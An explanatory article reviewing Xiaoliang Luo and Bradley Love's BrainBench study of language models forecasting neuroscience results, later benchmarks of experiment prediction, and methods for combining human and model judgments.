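# Xiaoliang Luo's case for using language models to forecast scientific results

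## Luo, Love and the BrainBench result

Xiaoliang (Ken) Luo is a researcher in computational neuroscience and machine learning who argues that large language models (LLMs) can help scientists choose and design experiments. LLMs are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Luo's argument starts from an experiment in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), in which LLMs did better than neuroscientists at identifying which of two versions of a study's findings was real. Luo and the paper's senior author, the cognitive scientist Bradley Love, take this as a sign that a model trained on the scientific literature can forecast what an experiment will find.

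Luo did a PhD at University College London (UCL) on how higher-level brain regions interact with sensory areas during concept learning, and stayed there as a postdoc. Luo's next post was a research fellowship at the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, according to Technology Networks' profile *Xiaoliang “Ken” Luo, PhD*. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), by Luo, Xu and colleagues, gives Luo's affiliation as a company, EmpiriQal Inc. Love was professor of cognitive and decision sciences at UCL before joining Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico as a senior research scientist in March 2025, according to The Transmitter's profile *Bradley Love*. On a personal website, Love lists the same post and says an interest in building systems for scientific discovery came from the BrainGPT project. The team uses the name BrainGPT for both the wider project and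 a general LLM given further training on neuroscience papers.

### Looking forward and looking backward

The team starts from the premise that the scientific literature has grown too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. Neuroscience is a hard case because thousands of papers may bear on a single question, any one of them may be noisy or fail to replicate, and the field ranges from molecules to behaviour, with different methods at each level. An LLM can process far more of the literature in training than a person can read, and the team hoped it would learn patterns linking methods to results, including faint ones that no single paper shows clearly.

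Existing tests could not show whether this happens. The team calls most science benchmarks for LLMs backward-looking because they ask for facts that the field already accepts. A forward-looking test asks the taker to predict unseen results. The team compares it to a table tennis fan guessing who will win the next set. The fan knows the players and has watched the match so far, but a breeze may still move the ball, so even a very good forecaster will sometimes be wrong.

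The team uses this contrast to reinterpret hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to produce false statements. They grant that it makes LLMs untrustworthy for tasks that rely on recall, such as summarising papers or supplying citations. But they attribute it to the model blending many partly relevant sources instead of retrieving one. Predicting the likely result of an experiment that nobody has run requires that kind of blending, because there is no stored fact to retrieve. The same behaviour then counts as generalisation or prediction. The argument is plausible, but the 2024 experiment tests only part of it. The models scored pairs of results that people had written and never composed their own, so the experiment did not test how good their freely generated predictions would be.

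### One item, step by step

The team named its forward-looking test BrainBench. Each item begins with an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. A neuroscientist changes the findings but leaves the background and methods alone, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions. In one example from the team's instructions, the original abstract reports enhanced long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons) and deficits in long-term depression (a lasting weakening). In the altered version, potentiation is impaired and depression is enhanced. The neuroscientist must also make the rest of the abstract match. If one sentence now says "decreases" and the next still refers to "this increase", a careful reader could identify the altered version without knowing any neuroscience.

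The team then ran each version through the model separately, after a fixed opening sentence that cast the model as a neuroscientist and announced an abstract. The model answered no question. It assigned a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) given all the tokens before it, and the team condensed these probabilities into one number, the perplexity. For an abstract X made up of tokens x₁ to xₜ, the formula is:

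PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens in a passage, so a lower score means the passage was more expected. The calculation averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

In the team's published illustration, version A has a perplexity of 1.459 and version B has a perplexity of 2.173. These correspond to typical probabilities per token of about 0.69 and 0.46. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Here that is A, the original, so the model is correct. The gap between the scores, 0.714, serves as the model's confidence. Both scores come from a schematic drawing, not from a particular abstract.

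Both versions of an abstract are identical up to the first altered word, so the text before it contributes the same log-probabilities to both scores. The difference comes from the altered words and from how well the later text fits them. In the supplement to their preprint of the study, Luo and colleagues tracked this difference token by token for one model, Mistral-7B. In 20% of the abstracts where the wrong version scored better at the first altered word, the correct version scored better by the end.

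### The scores

BrainBench has 200 items written by experts. The team tested them on 15 models from four families (Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), all released between November 2022 and September 2023. The results date from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. The team tested no commercial chat systems, because calculating perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

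On average, the models chose correctly 81.4% of the time and the human experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. All 15 models beat the human average, and the models' average was higher in all five of the test's subfields. Models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) did about as well as models ten times their size. Versions tuned for conversation scored two to four percentage points lower than their base models. The team also had GPT-4 write 100 more items, and the pattern held on those.

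The 171 human experts, whom the team recruited through social media and a newsletter, averaged ten years in neuroscience, and most were doctoral students, postdocs or faculty. Each judged nine items drawn at random, six of them from the expert-written set, so few of the abstracts can have fallen within a participant's own specialty. When the team kept only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the item, accuracy rose to 66.2%, but that fifth included ratings as low as about 50 out of 100. The team also excluded anyone who admitted to consulting outside sources. That rule is sensible for a test, but a scientist planning a study would start by consulting such sources. The models' 18-point margin is therefore over knowledgeable neuroscientists working from memory, and BrainBench did not measure how the models would do against specialists who had a day to read up.

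For each model, the team used the gap in perplexity as a measure of confidence, sorted the items by it, split them into 20 groups of ten, and found that accuracy rose with the gap. The experts were also more accurate when they rated their confidence higher. The team calls this calibration, meaning that a forecaster is right more often when more confident. This standard is looser than the one for weather forecasts, where it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance, because a gap in perplexity is not a stated probability. It still helps a user judge which forecasts to trust more, and Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) later relied on it to combine human and model judgments in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*.

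To build BrainGPT, the team further trained Mistral-7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience from about 333,000 abstracts and 123,000 full articles published between 2002 and 2022. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 8% of the model. One pass through the data took roughly 65 hours of graphics processor time, so an ordinary laboratory could use the method. The extra training raised accuracy from 83% to 86%.

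That gain is six items out of 200. The team's significance test does not directly test it, because it compares the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after training. Training on more neuroscience should lower the perplexity of all neuroscience prose, including the altered abstracts, so the test would give the same result whether or not the model had become better at picking the correct abstract. BrainGPT is probably somewhat better than its base model, but the evidence for the size of the improvement is weak.

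### Checks on the result

The models drew on the rest of the abstract, not just on whether an altered sentence sounded odd. When the team showed them only the sentences that contained an alteration, without background or methods, accuracy fell steeply. When the team instead filled the abstracts with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, accuracy landed between the results for full abstracts and isolated sentences. Part of the benefit of context therefore comes from neuroscience text in general and part from the details of the study at hand. These tests don't rule out that the background gave away some of the answer. Scientists write the background of an abstract when they already know the result, and their framing may hint at it in a way that a plan for an unrun experiment would not.

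The other obvious worry is memorisation, since training on the real abstract would lower a model's perplexity on it. The team compared each passage's perplexity with how well zlib, a standard compression program, could shrink it. Text that compresses badly but has low perplexity has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not. But the measure also failed to separate scientific articles known to be in a model's training data from articles known to be absent. The team suggests that models store papers that appear once in training as general patterns and not word for word. If so, the measure could not have detected the case that matters here, a single earlier exposure to a BrainBench abstract.

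Other evidence is stronger. The known training cutoffs, those for Galactica, Llama 2 and Falcon, all fall in 2022, before the abstracts appeared in print. The training data could still have included preprints, but if it had, items from early 2023 should have been easier than later ones. The team found no such trend. In the three largest models, the correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03.

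The cleanest check avoids the problem by controlling the training data. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, excluding preprints. The version with 124 million parameters scored 63%, matching the experts. It used a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) built from neuroscience text, and did worse with a general tokenizer, which splits technical terms that the neuroscience one keeps whole. A version with 774 million parameters scored 72%.

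So models that cannot have seen the answers still beat the experts, by about nine points instead of 18. The team attributes the rest of the gap to model size and training data quality. Its other results fit that explanation. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 70.5%, and Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained on carefully selected text, scored 82.5%.

### Reversed text

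Luo, Sun and Love raise the possibility that broad reasoning ability may have little to do with the result if a small network trained only on neuroscience papers can match neuroscientists. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) took this idea to an extreme in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*. They trained GPT-2 models on the same literature with every text reversed letter by letter, so that "apple" became "elppa", and tested them on reversed BrainBench items. No human language works this way. The reversed models predicted their texts less well overall than the forward models did. They picked the real abstract slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance. Compared with the forward models, their difficulty with each item also matched that of human experts less closely.

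Half a year later the group corrected its own study. By the chain rule of probability, a text has the same probability whether one calculates it from the first word or from the last, so a perfect model would show equal perplexity in both directions. Luo, Xu and colleagues proved this for any fixed ordering of the tokens. They then identified two errors in the earlier study that had in effect made the forward and backward models score different sequences. The study had left out the marker that opens a sequence, so the forward models never scored the first token and the backward models never scored the last, and it had built a separate tokenizer for the reversed text.

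With both errors fixed and 27 newly trained models, forward and backward training again gave similar accuracy on BrainBench. The difference in agreement with human experts disappeared, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.10. The main finding therefore holds, though in a milder form, because the corrected experiment reverses only the order of the tokens, not the letters within them.

Luo interprets these experiments as evidence that LLMs "are more general pattern-learning machines than human brains", as he told Smith in *How AI Tools Are Shaping the Future of Neuroscience*, an interview for Technology Networks. They extract whatever predictive structure the text contains, in either direction, and Luo warns against treating their success as evidence of human-like thinking. LLMs can forecast results without thinking like scientists if the literature contains regularities that carry over to the next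 study. Luo, Sun and Love suspect that it contains a great many, and their results suggest to them that many discoveries may largely be iterations of noisy signals from decades of earlier papers. The scores make that believable for the typical abstract in one neuroscience journal. However, BrainBench did not single out the findings that surprised the field, and an average over 200 abstracts cannot show how the models did on those.

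## Using forecasts to choose and design experiments

Luo wants to turn this kind of forecasting into a planning tool. A researcher would enter a proposed design and the findings they expect, and the model would rate how likely the various outcomes are. The researcher could then revise the design or spend the money on a different study. In the interview with Smith, Luo said that scientists would ideally test every hypothesis but lack the time and money, so a system that suggests the most promising experiments could help them use what they have. Luo also said that direct experimental evidence "remains irreplaceable" and that models like BrainGPT must be grounded in it. Forecasts would help scientists decide which experiments to run first, but would not count as evidence themselves.

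In the 2024 paper, Luo and colleagues imagine a more ambitious version, in which systems generate a set of possible results for a study and judge how likely each one is, while the scientist adjusts the design interactively. Love had outlined much the same idea before the team trained BrainGPT, in *Advancing Neuroscience Using Large Language Models*, a talk for the Foresight Institute. Researchers would give a model a study design, and it would generate the data patterns that the literature makes likely.

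Love suggested two further uses in November 2024 on touchNEUROLOGY's *Visionary Voices*, a podcast for health professionals. One is to estimate whether a finding will replicate. Repeating a study is slow and expensive, but a model given the study's methods and several possible patterns of results can indicate which pattern is most likely. The other is to adjust a study's design to increase its power, the probability that it detects a real effect.

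Both uses need more than BrainBench measured. BrainBench counts the published result as correct whether or not it would replicate, and a model trained on a literature with a shared error will tend to rate that error as likely. Power depends on the size of an effect, while a typical BrainBench item tests its direction or which brain region is involved. If the true effect is half as large as the model predicted, a study needs about four times as many participants as planned to keep the same power. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, cite a finding by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues that LLMs overestimate the size of effects in social science experiments.

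### The Parkinson's biomarker

Love's main example of what the tool could do appears in The Transmitter's *How neuroscientists are using AI*. Michael Schwarzschild, of Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital, discovered a potential biomarker (a measurable sign of a disease) for Parkinson's disease, and learned only later that studies from the 1980s and 1990s had hinted at similar findings. When the team tested their models on his finding, the models picked it as the most likely result. Love takes this to show that LLMs can uncover overlooked research and connect scattered papers.

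A single case, chosen when the team already knew the answer, can show that this sometimes happens but not how often. Love doesn't say which alternatives the models had to reject, how many other discoveries the team tried, or whether the training text included later work on the biomarker. Models that choose correctly four times in five on BrainBench would probably have got a single two-option item right anyway. The case also suits them unusually well, because the old papers contained the hint. A fair test would pick discoveries by a rule fixed in advance, include some that earlier papers didn't hint at, and count the failures.

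### What became of the tools

Love told the podcast's listeners to expect such tools "not years from now, but months from now", from the team or from somebody else. The later piece in The Transmitter still describes them as under development. It dates from March 2025 or after, since it lists Love at Los Alamos. The team was working with AE Studio, a software company, on open-source tools to predict study outcomes and assess whether past research would replicate, and was looking for resources to host them. The piece lists Luo with EmpiriQaL.ai, apparently the company in Luo's 2025 affiliation. Two years after Love's remark, it is unclear whether either company has released a working tool.

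The team released BrainGPT's weights and evaluation code with the original study, so a laboratory with a programmer could already score two versions of its own expected results. Love said in 2024 that the team still had to package the work so that non-experts could use it easily.

### From two options to a research plan

The team deliberately chose a two-option test as a first step, reasoning that a model must be able to identify likely results before it can help anyone choose an experiment. But on BrainBench a neuroscientist has already written the alternative, and one of the two versions is always correct. Someone planning an experiment must first think of the possible outcomes, and may miss the one that turns out to be true.

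Adding options also makes the task harder. A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose a language model's scores for false results follow a bell curve, and its scores for true results follow the same curve shifted upwards. A shift large enough to produce 81% accuracy with two options produces about 63% with four and 43% with ten. Guessing would give 10% with ten options, so 43% would still be useful to a planner, though much less impressive than 81%.

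Bansal and colleagues object to two-option tests for another reason. A choice between two options shows which one a model prefers, but not how large the difference will be. They are discussing tests that compare machine-learning ideas, but the point also applies to BrainBench. Someone dividing a budget among twenty possible studies also needs to know the size of the difference.

The background in a BrainBench abstract may also contain hints about the result, because scientists wrote it after they knew the result. Someone planning an experiment doesn't have those hints, so study plans that scientists registered before collecting data would make a cleaner test.

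### A harder test in the natural sciences

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) came closer to the planner's situation in *SciPredict*. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data for AI. They propose a workflow much like Luo's, in which a model predicts outcomes and researchers check whether the predictions are plausible, then run the promising experiments and archive the others. Their test has 405 tasks from experiments published after March 2025. Half of the tasks are in biology, including neuroscience, a quarter are in physics, and a quarter are in chemistry.

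For each task, specialists described the experimental setup and the measurements, then asked for the outcome. Forty per cent of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, 32% require a written answer, and 28% require a number. Another LLM grades the written answers against experts' criteria, and a number counts as correct if it falls within a range experts judged acceptable. The models could not search the web, where they might have found the papers.

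The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These were among the strongest available when Sehwag and colleagues ran the test, but they are now about a year old. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions and lowest on numerical ones. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that accuracy at this level is too low to guide experiments reliably.

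Much of the gap between 26% on SciPredict and 81% on BrainBench must come from the questions, so it doesn't show that forecasting collapsed. Guessing scores 50% on BrainBench, but on SciPredict it would earn roughly 10 to 13% from the multiple-choice questions and almost nothing from the rest. Human experts also scored far lower on SciPredict, at 20% against 63% on BrainBench.

The gap between models and people is a better basis for comparison. The average model led the average expert by 18 points on BrainBench, but the two were about level on SciPredict. One likely reason is that Sehwag and colleagues matched each SciPredict expert to questions in their own subfield, whereas BrainBench drew items at random from across neuroscience. The two tests also differ in the sciences covered, the models tested and the form of the answers, so this comparison cannot show how much any one difference reduced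 the models' lead.

In SciPredict, background notes that experts had compiled from earlier papers raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own notes first, accuracy usually fell below what they achieved with no notes. A planning tool of the kind Luo describes would therefore probably work better with a well-chosen set of papers than with background notes the model writes itself.

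### Two ways to measure confidence

The findings conflict more sharply on calibration. On BrainBench, models were more accurate when they were more confident, and Love has treated this as essential to any tool that scientists could trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked their models to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of either rating.

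The human experts were much better at judging which questions they could answer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Because they scored only about 20% overall, the most predictable group can have been no more than a quarter of their answers, but identifying it would still help someone planning experiments. The experts' ratings also predicted which questions the models were more likely to get right, so the models' accuracy varied systematically in a way that their own ratings failed to reflect.

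The BrainBench team measured models' confidence using perplexity, while Sehwag and colleagues used the models' own ratings. In the 2024 paper, the BrainBench team warned that asking a model in ordinary language may produce less reliable judgments than reading its internal probabilities. Sehwag and colleagues considered using probabilities but preferred stated confidence because commercial services usually withhold the probabilities, and because token probabilities are a poor measure of how certain a whole claim is.

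That second difficulty is much smaller on BrainBench, where the two texts match except for the altered findings. An open question has no such matched texts, so the perplexity gap can be calculated only after someone has written out the alternatives.

The difference in method could well explain much of the conflict. BrainBench's conversational models were also calibrated when confidence was measured by perplexity, so tuning a model for chat doesn't by itself remove calibration. SciPredict's harder questions may also have contributed. Separating the two explanations would require collecting both kinds of confidence from the same model on the same questions, which neither group did. For now, anyone building the tool must choose between open models with usable probabilities and stronger commercial models whose stated confidence may mean little.

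### Choosing among research ideas

AI research is a convenient field for testing experiment choice, because a computer can run the experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two research ideas with the same goal and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They collected 1,585 test pairs from conference papers, with at least one idea in each pair published after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% without further training. It scored 77% after training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and with a system that looked up related papers.

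The comparison with people is weaker than it first appears. On 45 pairs from natural language processing (NLP), the trained system got 29 right (64.4%), while a majority vote of five experts per pair got 22 (48.9%). When Wen and colleagues kept only the best expert for each topic, chosen by score on those same pairs, the experts got 27 right.

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas that NLP researchers had implemented for another study, and its accuracy was 63.6%. This test is closer to real planning because the ideas came before the experiments. The drop from 77% could mean that published descriptions contain hints from hindsight. But the system had done about as badly on the 45 published NLP pairs, so NLP results may simply be hard to predict.

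Later work has also found that training on past outcomes helps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a set of 11,488 idea pairs and found that, after such training, models with only 8 billion parameters could beat frontier models at comparing ideas. This supports the BrainGPT team's hope that laboratories could use small models on their own machines. It also suggests that BrainGPT, whose extra training was on general neuroscience text, might improve if trained on pairs of competing predictions with known outcomes.

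Bansal and colleagues tested whether recent models could predict scores, rather than only compare pairs. They had LLMs propose 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, ran each change, and kept 269 for analysis. They then gave five models the program, its current score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the score change 82% of the time. Its R² was 0.49, meaning that predictions and outcomes shared about half of their variation. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, reached 0.13.

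Bansal and colleagues use this to estimate how good a model's top-ranked idea will be. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, that idea's gain over the average idea will be, on average, √R² times the best idea's gain. For Opus 5.5 that is 70%. This is the most direct support so far for Luo's proposal, although it comes from small programming tasks and has no human comparison. Performance also varied between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another. Bansal and colleagues conclude that forecasts can already help decide which ideas to run first but cannot replace running them, which is close to Luo's position.

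They add that every model underestimated how much the changes would alter the score. For Opus 5.5, each unit of real change went with 0.61 units of predicted change. But a planner needs to estimate the real change from the predicted one, and the slope in that direction is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61, which is about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the real change was on average about a fifth smaller. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other four models, so a planner should discount the predicted gains.

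### Would step-by-step reasoning help?

In 2024, the BrainGPT team asked whether BrainGPT would predict better if it reasoned in steps before answering. It should do better if forecasting in neuroscience resembles logical deduction. The team suspected that forecasting depends instead on many noisy, intertwined signals from across the field, so reasoning in steps would not help. Others can check this guess with later models.

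The first evidence supported them. Wen and colleagues found that the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well as GPT-4.1 or only slightly better. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning left its accuracy at 48%, while training it on the outcomes alone raised it to 77%. But Wen and colleagues offer a less sweeping explanation, that a model starting near chance writes poor reasoning, which makes poor training material.

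The 2026 results fit that explanation better. When Bansal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting from lowest to highest, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The two weaker models barely changed. The gain clearly exceeded the noise for GPT-6 Astra and nearly did for Opus 5.5. So the team's guess, taken as a general rule about forecasting experiments, now looks wrong for the strongest models.

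The guess may still be right about neuroscience. Bansal and colleagues showed their models the exact code of each change, and the three strongest predicted less well without it. Code determines what a program will do, so a model can reason through it, but an abstract about two brain regions gives a model much less to work with. Running a current model on BrainBench at low and high reasoning settings would test the guess directly, but the test would need new items, because the 2023 abstracts have been public long enough to be in current models' training data.

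## Combining human and model judgments

Luo, Love and their co-authors don't recommend that a scientist planning an experiment simply defer to LLMs, even if LLMs forecast results better than neuroscientists do. But they have described the human role in different ways.

### From "teammates" to "tools"

Luo and colleagues changed how they described the role of LLMs between the preprint of the BrainBench study and the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In the preprint's abstract, they foresaw a future in which humans and LLMs "team together to make discoveries", which became LLMs that "assist humans in making discoveries" in the published abstract. In the introduction, they replaced a "partnership" between scientists and machines with scientists "leveraging advanced machines". They discussed what would make LLMs "effective teammates" in the preprint, and what would make them "effective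 tools" or let them form "ensembles" with people in the published version. They also cut a passage that compared how LLMs learn to how scientists build intuitions over years of reading papers, attending conferences and analysing data.

The change is only partial, since the preprint already calls LLMs tools in one place and the published paper keeps the phrase "effective teams" once. In the published version, Luo and colleagues also added that combining human and machine judgments beats either alone on BrainBench. The 2025 paper behind that claim, by Yáñez and colleagues, uses "teammates" throughout. In the interview with Smith, Luo instead called LLMs tools and said that scientists must keep their own judgment.

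The team's method for combining judgments treats the person's answer as one input to a formula, and the result can differ from that answer. A scientist who used the model as a tool could instead ignore its output.

### The formula

Yáñez, Luo, Valerio Minero and Love published the method in the journal *Patterns*. Each member of a team picks one of two options and reports a confidence. The choice supplies a sign, plus for option A and minus for option B, and the confidence supplies a size. Logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the probability of one of two outcomes, then learns from items with known answers how much weight each member deserves. For one person and one model, the formula is:

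p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M)))

Here x_H and x_M are the signed confidences of the human and the machine, β_H and β_M are their weights, and β₀ is a constant. The constant should be close to zero, because which version counts as A is arbitrary. The team chooses A when p(A) is above 50%.

Suppose, for example, that the constant is zero, the person has a weight of 1 and the model has a weight of 2. The person picks A with a confidence of 0.9, and the model picks B with a confidence of 0.2. The evidence for A is 1 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5, which the formula converts to a probability of about 62%. The team therefore chooses A, the person's answer, even though the model has twice the weight. If the model's confidence had been above 0.45, the team would have chosen B.

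In the real data, people rated their confidence on a slider, while the models' confidence was measured as the gap in perplexity. The weights therefore have to convert between the two scales and also reflect each member's reliability, so a member with twice the weight is not necessarily twice as reliable.

The method simplifies a Bayesian one that Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022. Each extra team member adds a term to the sum. The calculation takes seconds on a desktop computer, while the Bayesian method would have taken 12 to 13 days. The simpler method was also more accurate for teams of one person and one LLM.

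### Two conditions for a better team

Yáñez and colleagues use the term complementarity to mean that a team does better than any of its members alone. They say this requires the members to be calibrated, as both people and models were on BrainBench, and to make different errors. If a person were wrong wherever the model was, the person's answers could never correct the model's.

The evidence that models and experts make different errors comes from the 200 expert-written BrainBench items. Luo and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty for experts, using the share who answered correctly, and for each model, using the gap in perplexity. The average correlation was 0.15 between a model's ranking and the experts', and 0.75 between two models' rankings. Models thus tend to struggle with the same items as each other rather than the items experts find hard.

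The real contrast is probably somewhat smaller than in those figures. The experts gave 1,011 answers, about five per item, so the estimate of how hard each item was for them is noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The models' scores have no such noise. But noise alone could turn a true correlation of 0.75 into 0.15 only if the items were almost equally hard for experts, which is unlikely.

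### The test

Yáñez and colleagues tried the method on the 100 BrainBench items that GPT-4 had written. They used 503 expert judgments from the original study and three chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To score the teams fairly, they learned the weights from 99 items and applied them to the remaining one, repeating this for each item.

Adding a person improved all seven possible combinations of the three models, including each model on its own. The human judgments were useful mainly when the experts were confident. Experts were right 82% of the time in the top third of the confidence scale, which held 144 of the 503 judgments, compared with 67% in the middle third and 63% in the bottom third.

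When Yáñez and colleagues removed confidence by setting every value to 1, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one. The formula makes this almost inevitable for a team of two. In the invented example, the evidence for A would become 1 − 2 = −1, so the team would follow the model in every disagreement. In a larger team, the person can still side with one model against another, but the models will rarely disagree if the same items are hard for them. Confidence mattered less in a second task, where people and image classifiers sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. Adding a person helped there with or without confidence.

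The result has two weaknesses that the authors don't discuss. First, their significance test treats each combination of members as a separate data point, although they all share the same judgments and the same three related models. The very small p-value therefore reflects how consistent the gain was across combinations, and is a poor guide to whether the gain would recur with new experts or new models. Second, the "person" in each team is a composite of 171 people with a single shared weight. A laboratory would want to know how much its own members add, which may vary a great deal.

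Yáñez and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit, that they chose conditions that favoured teaming. They used the GPT-4 items, on which people trailed the models by less than on the expert-written ones, and three models that were weaker than others available. They made these choices because a vastly better model may leave people nothing to add, which they expect to happen more often if LLMs keep improving. A person can correct a model only where it is wrong, so a model that is right 95% of the time leaves at most five percentage points to gain. The summary from Yáñez's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, omits these choices, and its title, *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, makes the finding sound more general than it is.

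### Evidence from other human-AI teams

Most human-AI teams don't achieve complementarity. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses how much this depended on which partner was stronger. When the person was better, the team beat its best member by 0.46. When the AI was better, as it is on BrainBench, the team fell short by 0.54.

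Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, so their results might have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers, all on generative AI, and found the same pattern. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI on its own. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as something to test in future experiments, not as proof of cause.

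These averages don't contradict the BrainBench result, because they mostly come from experiments in which people worked with an AI system, and people who see an AI's answer can be misled by it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Yáñez and colleagues combined answers that people and models had given separately, so neither could mislead the other.

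Keeping the members apart also has a drawback, because a formula that weighs two answers cannot give a correct answer when both are wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as requiring an exchange of information, after which a team may settle on an answer that neither member first proposed. Yáñez and colleagues' teams would not meet this definition. Someone planning an experiment may need a possibility that neither the scientist nor the model had listed, and discussion is more likely to produce one than a weighted sum is.

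Pooling separate human and model answers doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a related method with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model scored 68.9% and a majority vote of human participants scored 49.9%. A rule that chose between their answers according to confidence scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78%. The actual rule fell far short because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

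The participants were non-specialists recruited from an online platform, and the measure of confidence was the model's own stated rating, which also failed on SciPredict. Perplexity might have worked better, but it is rarely available for commercial models such as GPT-5-mini.

Some teams succeed even when people see the AI's advice. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants made stock-ordering decisions with help from an LLM and a conventional planning algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 achieved by either a person with the algorithm or the LLM with the algorithm, whichever did better.

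The case for including human judgment in forecasts is therefore strongest when the person performs about as well as the model. This may be true of specialists working in their own subfield, such as SciPredict's experts, who matched the models in accuracy and were better calibrated. Testing the team's formula on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions would show more about its value to a laboratory than testing it again with Llama 2.

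### Prediction and explanation

Luo and colleagues expect LLMs to replace humans at prediction. They expect human experts to provide the scientific explanations that go with the predictions, a role that doesn't depend on matching the models' accuracy.

Prediction and explanation call for different information. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease that can cause headaches and involuntary movements. These side effects are correlated with the drug's benefits, so a model could use a headache to predict that a patient's symptoms will improve. A causal explanation leaves the headache out because the headache doesn't cause the improvement. A model can use any such clue to score better on BrainBench, so a scientist can't tell from its preference for one result whether that preference reflects a mechanism in the brain or a habit in how neuroscientists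 report their findings.

Love has also discussed the possibility that simple scientific explanations may not last. In July 2024 he was a guest on *AI & I*, a podcast from the online publication Every. Every's episode notes list among the topics why clean scientific explanations "may be a thing of the past", which is the show's wording, not Love's. In the introduction, Every's *The AI-powered Era of Scientific Discovery Is Here*, the host gives the example of a craving for sugary, greasy food. One specialist blames a stress hormone, another gut bacteria, a third a brain region and a fourth seasonal depression, but the truth is more complicated than any of these accounts. If most of neuroscience is like this, a model that tracks thousands of weak influences may predict well even though nobody can briefly explain why. Experts would then have less to explain than the 2024 paper implies.

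The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta offers a reason to resist that conclusion. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Chirimuuta holds that simple models of the brain can give better understanding even when they predict less well, because understanding always requires leaving out part of the truth. On this view, finding that the brain is complicated doesn't make a simple explanation obsolete, because the explanation was never a complete description.

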